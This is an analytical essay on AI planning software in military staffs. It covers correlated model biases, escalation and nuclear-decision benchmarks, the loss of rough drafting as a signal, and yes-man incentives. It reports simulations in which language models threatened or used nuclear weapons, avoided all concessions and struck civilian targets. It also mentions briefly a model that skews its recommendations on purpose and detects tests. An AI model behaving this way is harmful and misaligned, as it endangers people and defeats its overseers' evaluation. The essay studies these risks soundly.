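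Keeping the best people makes up for most of the loss from halving the staff, as War on the Rocks suggests, but not for the loss from taking them off the drafting. In this example, three experts who only review catch the error less often than six ordinary officers who do the same, and much less often than three experts who built the estimates.

The assumption that reviewers are half as likely to object may be too pessimistic. An officer who finds fault with software doesn't offend a colleague who stayed up all night, so he may speak more freely. But he may also have fewer objections to raise. War on the Rocks acknowledges that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a very different mental task from building one. Yet it suggests the running estimate as the first place to look for work to hand to AI, and officers get their own figures from keeping that estimate. An engineer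 who no longer tracks the river can question the software's depth figure, but he has no figure of his own to show that it is wrong.

The supply of experienced officers could also shrink. Today's experts learned to challenge plans partly by writing their own and having others criticize them. If their successors only review plans, a headquarters may eventually have trouble filling the posts it reserved for challengers. War on the Rocks warns that a staff can lose the habit of planning without machines, though its main concern is what happens when the network fails or the data is bad.

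A quicker safeguard would be for each section to write down a few key figures and one option before it opens the AI's draft. For the river crossing, the figures might be the depth, the march time and the fuel required. This would take perhaps twenty minutes, a significant delay when the software needs less than one, but any difference between the section's figures and the draft's would give the staff something specific to argue about.

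A War on the Rocks article calls for the Pentagon to test its ideas in a pilot headquarters. The pilot could measure the two losses separately by running the same exercise with large and small staffs. Half the staffs of each size would build their own estimates, and the rest would only review the AI's. The organisers could put one wrong march time in the draft and leave out one workable crossing, then count how often an objection reaches the commander.

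## The same preferences in every headquarters

An objection raised with one commander can stop a bad plan, but it does little about a preference that every headquarters shares, because no commander sees enough decisions to notice it. If an AI planner leads commanders to choose a bold plan in 5 more of every 100 decisions, a commander who makes 40 decisions a year will choose two more bold plans, and he will probably have a good reason for each. Across 100 such headquarters using the same planner, that comes to 200 more bold plans a year.

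How much this changes the force as a whole depends on how well the tilts of human staffs cancel one another out.

### How tilts add up

A tilt can be measured as the number of decisions in every 100 that a drafter moves toward bold plans, with moves toward cautious plans counted as negative. Suppose human tilts are as likely to be bold as cautious and have a standard deviation of 5 points, so that roughly two-thirds of staffs lie within 5 points of neutral. The average tilt of the whole force has a standard deviation of its own, which shows how far the force typically leans one way or the other:

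standard deviation of the average = σ × √[(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n]

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of a single staff's tilt, n is the number of staffs, and ρ is the correlation between any two staffs' tilts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

If 100 staffs have unrelated tilts, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, their average tilt has a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √100, or 0.5 points. If all 100 use one model, they share its tilt, and the standard deviation of the average is 5 points. Sharing a model therefore seems to make the force's typical overall tilt ten times as large.

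But officers attend the same schools and read the same manuals, so their staffs' tilts are probably correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.2. The variance of a staff's tilt is 25 (the square of 5), and a fifth of that, 5, comes from what all the staffs have in common. Averaging over 100 staffs reduces the remaining 20 to 0.2 but leaves the common 5 unchanged. The square root of 5.2 is about 2.3, so the shared model only roughly doubles the typical size of the average tilt.

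| Correlation between drafters' tilts | Standard deviation of the average tilt | Net decisions moved, out of 4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated staffs) | 0.5 points | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 points | 49 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 points | 91 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 points | 142 |
| 1 (one shared model) | 5 points | 200 |

The 0.2 is an assumption, and whether a shared planner is a large change or a modest one depends on the true correlation among human staffs. There is some reason to think it is well above zero. If officers learn to err on the side of overstating threats, as Davidson and colleagues report, most staffs will lean toward larger forces, and adding more staffs won't cancel that out. With a correlation of 0.2, even 10,000 staffs would have an average tilt of about 2.2 points.

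It is hard to measure how much human staffs share the same biases. A researcher could give many staffs the same planning problems and count how often they agree, but that count would include cases where they agreed because one plan was plainly better.

The comparison also assumes that a model's tilt is typically as large as a staff's. If models' tilts had a standard deviation of 2 points, a force sharing one model would lean slightly less than a force whose human staffs' tilts had a correlation of 0.2.

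The US military is also unlikely to use only one model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists its decision-support programmes up to July 2025, which drew on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. If five models with unrelated tilts each served 20 headquarters, the average tilt would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, almost the same as for the human staffs. If the models' tilts had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 3.9 points. Buying from several vendors therefore helps less the more their models tilt the same way.

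### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers who study hiring and lending call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines it as the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field contains the same plant.

The harm can occur without a sudden shock like a crop disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group can make worse decisions when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member acting alone. Their main example is employers screening job applicants.

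Headquarters compete for the same equipment. If a division has one bridging company and the AI planner recommends a bridge crossing to all three brigades, each recommendation may be sound, but the division can't carry out all three at once. The division's staff would probably catch the conflict. It would have more trouble dealing with an enemy who has watched one brigade and can guess what the others will do.

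Hedden and Raghavan think critics of monoculture rely too much on the comparison with farming. They doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and they find that some arguments about people's agency count against monoculture while others favor it. Those objections concern people such as job applicants, so they don't settle the question for armies. But armies also have a reason to value uniformity, because a division can coordinate three brigades more easily if their plans use the same assumptions.

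AI drafters can also share only part of a system. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components produce more uniform outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that users adapt for particular tasks) gave mixed results that depended heavily on how users adapted it. Two rival AI planners trained on much the same text might therefore favor similar options. Two headquarters using the same foundation model might still get drafts that favor different options if they give it different instructions.

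### How alike different models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts and scores near 0 for unrelated ones. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

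These scores make models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two mottos resemble each other more than a motto resembles a recipe. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither team collected people's answers to the same requests, so their results can't show whether models are more uniform than people.

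The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers, and the rest used many different metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

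The rarer metaphors came mostly from answers that offered several at once. Of the 37 metaphors the models produced, 26 never appeared alone in an answer, and the river's share rose to 85 percent among answers that gave only one metaphor. AI planners may behave similarly. A planner asked for four courses of action might list different alternatives in different headquarters but still recommend the same kind of plan in all of them, and an inspector who looked only at the lists would miss that.

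### Leanings in military and nuclear decisions

We need a more direct test of whether models share leanings on the use of force. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. The researchers came from the think tank CSIS and from Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon.

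The models differed significantly only on escalation, where Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model were much more likely to recommend force than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also shared a tendency to recommend less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In scenarios with two choices, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia.

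Those models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them. The same two organisations tested eight newer models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios. The team varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences to some versions to raise the stakes. Each model answered all 9,514 versions five times, with the options in random order.

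| Decision | Pairs of models that differed significantly, out of 28 | Cases where all five runs gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 27 | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 10 | 65% |
| How strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme | 5 | 63% |
| Whether to acquire nuclear weapons | 0 | 99% |

Every model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time, though many human advisers might give the same advice. The models differed widely on escalation. ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent of responses and GLM in 23 percent, almost always as a threat. An armed force that switched from one model to the other would change that rate by 15 percentage points in every headquarters at once.

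A model can have a consistent bias even if its answers vary from run to run. DeepSeek recommended a nuclear threat in 20 percent of escalation responses, and for 42 percent of the escalation prompts, its five runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If 100 headquarters consulted it separately, they would get different advice, which might look like a healthy range of opinion across the force. On average, about 20 would still be advised to make a nuclear threat, and that average would hold as long as the model and the kind of problem stayed the same.

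The leanings do change with the problem. Across all eight models, the nuclear rate was 31 percent when the advice was for North Korea and 10 percent when it was for the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 points but did not significantly change the rates of five of the other models. A model's leaning on one subject is also a poor guide to its leaning on another. GLM and Gemini both refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 percent of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful in escalation.

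Jensen and colleagues also ran a small follow-up in which models could reject the listed options and propose another. On arms control, they did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed some form of conditional cooperation. Different models can evidently arrive at the same unlisted option, but people might well have suggested it too.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had models make decisions over the course of a crisis. (This Payne, of King's College London, is not the one who studied presidents' bargaining with the military.) GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, with 450 marking the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, but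 the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

The models differed in how far they escalated. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. But none of the three chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

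If AI planners leave concessions out of an option set as consistently as these models avoided them, switching vendors won't restore them. But the game may have encouraged the models to avoid concessions. They played rival leaders and were sometimes instructed that an opportunity might not come again. No human players faced the same scenarios. Payne cites a 2024 study of a simulated US–China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

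*Red Lines and Grey Zones* found a similar mix of difference and agreement in targeting. It ran 30 simulated conflicts with each of three models, with six countries taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns. Llama-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, though only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations, were far more common. Their averages were proportionally closer, at 17.43, 16.83 and 14.77, and did not differ significantly.

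If current models follow the same pattern, choosing a different vendor could reduce plainly unlawful strikes without much affecting the doubtful ones. Doubtful strikes are more likely than plainly unlawful ones to appear in an option set, because a legal adviser would immediately object to bombing a hospital.

These tests show that models have measurable leanings and share some of them. They don't provide a correlation for the formula, because none of them measured how far each model was from a neutral choice. The models differ enough on escalation that models from five vendors could partly offset one another, but they might do so very little on concessions and dual-use targets.

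### A shared tilt is easier to find

Uniformity also has an advantage, because it makes a tilt easier to detect. Suppose an inspector collects decisions between two evenly matched plans, one bold and one cautious. An untilted drafter should recommend the bold plan half the time. The inspector wants to catch a drafter who recommends it 60 percent of the time, with an 80 percent chance of success and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The number of decisions he needs is:

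n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

If only 12 of a headquarters' 40 yearly decisions are comparable in this way, one staff takes 16 years to produce 194. By then its officers will have changed several times, so the inspector would be testing a series of different staffs. A hundred headquarters sharing one model produce 1,200 comparable decisions a year and reach 194 in two months.

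| Share of recommendations for the bold plan | Decisions needed | One staff | 100 headquarters sharing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 65 years | 8 months |
| 60% | 194 | 16 years | 2 months |
| 70% | 47 | 4 years | 2 weeks |

The inspector may not have to wait even that long, because he can give the model 194 invented missions in an afternoon, before any headquarters uses it. The missions must differ, since asking about one river crossing 194 times would show only how the model responds to that crossing. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues treated the scenario as their unit of analysis, so their escalation findings are based on 76 scenarios rather than the many thousands of responses.

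A shared tilt is also easier to correct. The developer can adjust one model, or the Army can warn every commander that the planner tends to recommend bold plans. Correcting the habits of 100 staffs could take a generation. An army that used a shared planner and tested it properly might therefore have less tilt than it does now.

This advantage depends on someone counting recommendations across headquarters, because each one that shares the model still sees only its own 12 decisions a year. The Army would have to collect the recommendations, many of them classified, from every headquarters and record which plan was the bold one.

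### Tilts that counting would miss

The calculation assumes that an untilted drafter would recommend the bold plan half the time, but real missions don't come in evenly matched pairs. If bold plans were better in 60 percent of cases, the test would fail a planner that always chose the better plan and pass one that chose the bold plan only half the time. Jensen and colleagues had neither correct answers nor human answers to compare with their models' choices. They note that calling a difference between countries a bias would require a neutral reference point. Comparing two models can show that they lean differently, but not which is closer to neutral.

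The Army could use experienced officers' choices as the reference point. But if doctrine biases all of those officers toward larger forces, the test would treat their bias as neutral. A planner with the same bias would pass, and one that corrected for it would look biased.

Model updates also make testing harder. A result applies to the version tested, and a vendor may replace that version before the inspector has enough data. If the vendor updates the model every month, 100 headquarters make only about 100 comparable decisions with each version, and the chance of catching a 60 percent lean falls from 80 percent to about 50 percent. Testing on invented missions avoids this problem, but the Army would have to repeat the tests after every update and after any change to the instructions or doctrine it gives the planner.

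A tilt that appears only in a crisis may also go undetected in routine decisions. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, with a median peak of 175, which corresponds to nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, above the level of a strategic nuclear threat. These medians come from only six and eight appearances, and only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change. Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline.

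An inspector who tested GPT-5.2 only on problems without a deadline would have approved it as cautious, and he could not rely on field records to correct the mistake quickly. If one comparable decision in 100 is made under deadline pressure, 100 headquarters produce 12 such decisions a year, and he would again have to wait 16 years for enough records.

Payne recommends testing models under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios. Testers can easily add a deadline once they know it matters, but it is harder to guess which other features of a real crisis could change a model's recommendations. It is harder still if the model deliberately skews its recommendations and can detect tests.

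## When well-written alternatives cost almost nothing

An AI planner that favours bold plans still has to present alternatives. When a human staff favours one plan, it often writes the others quickly, so the paragraph on supply is short, the sketch has no timings, and nobody has worked out which company carries the bridging equipment. The commander can tell from these gaps that his officers don't expect him to choose that plan. An AI planner can fill in all of those details in seconds, even for a weak plan.

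### What rough work tells a commander

Suppose a commander starts at even odds that an alternative is serious, meaning that the drafter developed it as a plan the brigade might really carry out. His staff polishes 90 percent of its serious alternatives and 20 percent of its throwaways. When he sees a polished one, the chance that it is serious is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82 percent

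By the same reasoning, a rough alternative from a human staff has only an 11 percent chance of being serious. If an AI planner polishes 95 percent of both the serious and the non-serious alternatives, the chance stays at 50 percent whether an alternative is polished or rough. A commander who still interprets polish as he learned to with a human staff will be 82 percent sure that a polished alternative is serious when he should be 50 percent sure.

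Those percentages are invented, but something similar has happened to employers who hire through written applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short tasks. Before language models, a worker who tailored his proposal to the job had usually put effort into it, and effort predicted whether he would finish the work. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $26 cut in the bid. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker completed the job. In a simulated market where proposals carry no information about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

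*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the same site introduced a tool that wrote cover letters, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, starting in the first month. The correlation also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them from letters written with it. An officer who spends all night on a plan to ford the river may likewise get no credit for it once software writes the other plans.

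Commanders will probably adjust more slowly than employers did, because an employer finds out whether the person he hired did the job, while a commander never learns whether the plan he rejected would have worked. The employers turned to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 percent. Those scores may have been a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about a worker explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. An AI planner's track record has a further gap, because it covers only the plans that commanders chose.

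Uniform polish has the advantage that serious options no longer lose credibility because they are badly written. In the example, a tenth of the staff's serious alternatives arrive rough, and the commander reasonably doubts them. If the ford is one of these, good writing helps the commander compare it more fairly with the bridge. Losing rough writing as a signal therefore hurts a commander whose staff used to pad its sets with throwaways, but may help one whose staff had good ideas and no time to write them up.

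A commander can also test alternatives without relying on how well they are written. Brender wants planners to list the main risks to a mission and then find more than one way to counter each. For instance, a unit might suppress enemy air defences with artillery or distract them with a deception. Plans that rest on different counters differ in substance, and staff can compare them in numbers, such as sixty minutes without enemy fire against thirty. An AI planner could produce those numbers as smoothly as the rest of the plan, so staff would need to check them against their own estimates.

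### Why a cheap second set may not help

When drafting takes little effort, it is also easier for the commander to refuse an option. In the agenda-setter model, a commander whose ideal is 40 accepts anything up to 60 if a redraft is as bad for him as an option 20 points from his ideal. If software reduces that burden to 1 point, he accepts nothing above 41.

This assumes that the redraft always produces the option he wants. Suppose it does so with probability r, and otherwise leaves him with the original offer. If that offer is d points from his ideal, accepting it loses him d. Asking for a redraft loses him the redraft cost, c, plus d whenever the second set is no better, which comes to c + (1 − r)d on average. He accepts the first offer if d is no larger than that, so:

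highest level he accepts = his ideal + (c ÷ r)

The limit is 80, where doing nothing becomes just as good.

| Redraft cost | Chance that the second set has the missing option | Highest level he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 100% | 41 |
| 1 | 10% | 50 |
| 1 | 5% | 60 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 80 |

A redraft that takes almost no effort but works one time in twenty restrains the drafter no more than one that takes a lot of effort but always works. A chance that low is plausible. The commander may think there is a one in five chance that the brigade can ford the river, and a one in four chance that the planner would list the ford if the brigade could cross there, which multiply to 5 percent.

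A second set is unlikely to include a missing option, mainly because the same system writes both sets. If it left out the ford because it misread the river's depth, or because of a bias, it will probably leave it out again and reword the bridge options. The commander can easily ask ten times, but ten sets with the same gap may only persuade him that fording is impossible. He also has less reason to ask in the first place, because two polished alternatives suggest a thorough search, whereas two thin ones from a human staff would have hinted that nobody had looked very hard.

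Quick redrafting helps a commander most when he can name the option that is missing. If he tells the planning software to draft a crossing at the ford, the second set of options will include one, and the redraft takes only a minute. The software helps him much less if he has never thought of the ford.

### DASH-3 and the speed of drafting

In September 2025, the Air Force measured how quickly software can produce options. The trial, DASH-3, was the third in a series in which software developers and military operators worked on the same planning problems. Six company teams and one from the Air Force's own experimentation unit took part, along with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning long-range strikes and moving aircraft to a new base.

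The figures that War on the Rocks cites come from DASH-3. Software took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes, and 97 percent of the software's options were viable, compared with 48 percent of the people's. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* attributes the 97 percent to the "best in machine-class" software. The comparison is therefore between the best machine result and typical human performance, and the Air Force doesn't give the other tools' viability rates.

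Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that that tool's developers had also prepared its data, while the people worked at a disadvantage. The operators had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, and were deliberately put under stress. One of them had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. DASH-3 shows that well-prepared software can beat hurried people on problems outside their training. That situation does occur in war, but it isn't the usual one for a brigade staff planning a river crossing.

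The previous trial, DASH-2, better shows how much checking such software creates. The software wrote ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rates the software's accuracy as on par with people's, so the human plans presumably had faults too.

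Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, a single problem would take five hours. Much of the work of redrafting would move from writing to checking, and a commander who skipped the checking would have to trust the software's own ranking.

Viable options may also differ very little. Ten crossings of the same bridge, five minutes apart, could all be viable. Ohlund describes a bomber that can attack from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. Those might be real alternatives, but the Air Force reports no measure of how much the options differed. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that after a follow-on trial in May 2026, Ohlund again pointed to the "volume of viable options", with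 the analysis still under way.

### How varied are generated plans?

Software can generate thousands of plans that contain very few distinct ideas. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that decides where to place a battalion's platoons to stop an enemy advance. It simulates each placement, keeps the best 256, and builds new placements from those. Many of the best ones looked alike, so the researchers grouped them and showed the decision-maker only the best of each group. With seven platoons they got 51 groups, and only two contained a plan that stopped the enemy.

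Even 51 overstates the variety, because the grouping combines how differently two plans place the platoons with how differently they turn out. Moving one platoon out of seven, with a change in the result of half the full range, counts as the same difference as moving four platoons with no change in the result. The software also ignores terrain and weather, and it uses a search procedure and a genetic algorithm rather than a language model. Still, its results may explain why throwaway options are so common. If a problem has only two kinds of workable plan, a staff or an AI planner that must present three options has to pad the set.

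Another approach is to define in advance what counts as a different option. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, did this for scenario planning, in which analysts prepare an organisation for several possible futures. A good set of scenarios differs structurally instead of varying one base case. Their program treats two scenarios as different only if they end differently on factors the analyst has chosen, and it doesn't favour likely endings over unlikely ones. For six countries, the factor was which of the 15 pairs were at war. Starting from the situation in January 2021 and allowing up to five events, the program found eight endings, which included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. (The researchers built it after those wars, so hindsight may have helped.)

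For the river crossing, the factors might be where the brigade crosses and whether it does so by day or night. With two bridges and a ford, the program would have to include all six combinations, and it couldn't drop the ford just because the bridges scored better. But whoever lists the crossing points could still leave the ford out.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how varied language models' military plans are. The closest comparison with people comes from teaching. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems and comments on students' essays written by six language models with those written by human experts. Each model's output was less varied than the experts'. The models' maths problems scored 41 to 112 percent higher on a measure of similarity in meaning. In their essay comments, the models did even more of what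 teachers already did most. Requests for mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, made up 48 percent of the teachers' comments and 73 percent of the models'.

The comparison somewhat favours the human writers. The essay comments came from 61 teachers, who would vary more than one brigade staff does. The maths problems came from a single curriculum, but its writers knew which problems they had already written, whereas a model given the basic instructions wrote one problem at a time. When Tan and colleagues asked for 20 different answers at once, the answers varied more, but mostly in surface features, and the range of things students had to do did not widen.

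Schaeffer and colleagues are more optimistic because they found that prompting reliably raises the measured diversity of models' answers. Both findings can be right, because a score of how different texts look can rise while the number of ideas stays the same. Tan and colleagues partly dealt with this by replacing names, numbers and quotations with placeholders before comparing texts. For the essay comments, that widened the gap between the models and the teachers. A staff could likewise blank out the unit names, places and times in a set of options. If two courses of action then read almost identically, they probably fail the Army's test that options differ significantly.

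### When a narrower choice helps

A set of options without much variety can still lead to better decisions if the drafter is competent and wants what the commander wants. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out on a grid of 100 squares. An AI system scored every burning square and greyed out those that scored too far below the best, and the player had to choose from the rest.

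The researchers varied how strict the system was, from allowing players only its top choice to allowing every burning square. At the best setting, players did 29.65 percent better than people playing without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone, which was itself much better than unaided people. The 2.31 percent gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best setting from many after seeing the results.

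A drafter can therefore help a decision-maker by leaving options out. The system strongly influenced players, who couldn't pick a greyed-out square, and most of that influence was good for them. The strength of its influence alone would not distinguish it from a harmful system. Even the version that beat the AI left people something to contribute, which is a reason not to hand the whole choice to the software.

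The result depends on conditions that a headquarters can't easily reproduce. The AI and the players had the same goal, to save as much forest as possible, and the game scored every choice. The researchers found the right degree of strictness by having people play 16,000 games, but an army can't repeat a battle thousands of times to learn how many options to show its commanders. The players were also members of the public in what Straitouri and colleagues call a toy game, while a brigade commander may know something about the river that the planner doesn't.

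The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the AI is biased. The system always kept its highest-scoring squares among the players' options, so a hidden bias toward saving one corner of the forest would have narrowed the choices in that corner's favor, and the players could not have overruled it. A commander, by contrast, can propose his own plan if he thinks of one.

### Sets from rival drafters

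A second drafter, working from the same order without seeing the first set, might supply the option that the first one missed. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. Suppose each drafter leaves out the ford 30 percent of the time. With a correlation of ρ between their omissions, the chance that both leave it out is:

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

If the omissions are unrelated, this comes to 9 percent. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 13 percent, and with 0.77 it is 25 percent, hardly better than having one drafter.

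The last two correlations roughly match published figures for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from other research, so the gap might be smaller if people and models answered the same questions. Models with similar forecasting errors might still generate different river crossings. But these figures make it risky to assume that models from three companies provide three independent opinions.

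Different models also give similar answers to open-ended writing requests. When Jiang and colleagues collected answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request, those came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model. A buyer may not know when two products use nearly the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

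The Air Force already has a way to run rival planners. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a government-owned "orchestrator" that runs competing companies' applications in one test environment. Its stated purposes are to make integration easier and to avoid dependence on one vendor, but the Air Force could also use it to give several planners the same problem and count how many different ideas they produce. Giving them all the same data would make the comparison fair but weaken the safeguard, because a wrong river depth would rule out the ford in every planner's options.

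A small group of officers who write one or two options by hand would probably be a more independent source of alternatives, though a slower one. Whoever merges the two sets could drop the ford as easily as any other drafter, so the commander should see both originals. Where the sets agree, the commander learns fairly little, because both may reflect the same doctrine. If only the officers list the ford, he can ask the planner for a full plan for it and have one within minutes.

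## No career to protect, but a training history

Staff officers who draft options know that the commander reading them may also write their evaluations. An AI planner has no promotion or pension at stake, so it has one less reason to tell the commander what he wants to hear, but also one less reason to double-check details such as the depth of a river. Whether its recommendation deserves more trust than a staff officer's depends on how candid and careful its training and instructions have made it.

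### What careers do to advice

Promotion depends heavily on what superiors think of an officer, which gives him a reason to agree with them. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, use an economic model to show that competition for promotion can make employees agree too much with their supervisor's existing opinion when that opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Both conditions apply to a confident commander, who starts with a strong opinion and never learns how a rejected plan would have turned out.

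Service loyalty can also affect advice. An Air Force officer on a joint staff will eventually return to the Air Force, where he may find it hard to explain why he recommended a smaller role for aircraft.

Bad work can also damage an officer's career. If his estimates keep proving wrong, he may lose his commander's trust and then his post, and a court martial can convict him if he signs an official statement he knows to be false in order to deceive. These penalties deter only errors that somebody might discover, so they probably make officers more careful about march times than about whether a supply risk is "moderate".

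Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains how a firm that wants hard-working employees can end up with flatterers. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarizes the theory with an example in which a boss has a rough estimate of some number and asks an employee for a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee only by how close their answer is to the boss's own estimate. Hard work helps the employee a little, because accurate answers tend to be close to each other, but finding out what the boss thinks helps much more.

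For example, a commander might have to choose between a bridge and a ford, only one of which is right. His own first view is right 60 percent of the time, his staff's is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. He will be right 70 percent of the time if the staff gives honest advice and he follows it, but only 60 percent of the time if the staff echoes his view.

Now suppose the staff gets credit whenever it agrees with him. A staff that tosses a coin agrees half the time. An honest staff that does all the work agrees this often:

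0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

Doing the work raises the staff's agreement with the commander 4 percentage points above that of a coin flip, and learning the commander's view in advance and repeating it raises agreement by another 46 points.

The echo also makes the commander too confident. When an honest staff independently reaches the same view as he does, that view is right in 78 percent of cases (0.42 ÷ 0.54). If he mistakes an echo for independent agreement, he will be 78 percent sure of choices that are right 60 percent of the time.

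The honest staff disagrees with the commander in 46 of every 100 decisions, and by following it he improves 28 and makes 18 worse. The echoing staff changes none of them, so in this case less influence means worse decisions overall.

*Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses of yes-men usually announce their opinions, whereas a boss in the model should hide his until the last moment. An Army commander has reason to speak early, because his planning guidance keeps the staff from working on plans he can't use. In *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) model a similar trade-off. A manager who shares what she knows makes her subordinate's search easier, but she can also weaken his reason to search, so she may do better to keep quiet.

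Prendergast concludes that a firm may be better off giving up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. That supports using a drafter with no career, provided something else makes it do the work. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), however, show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. On their account, an army could also get better advice by changing how it rewards officers.

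### Pandering without a career

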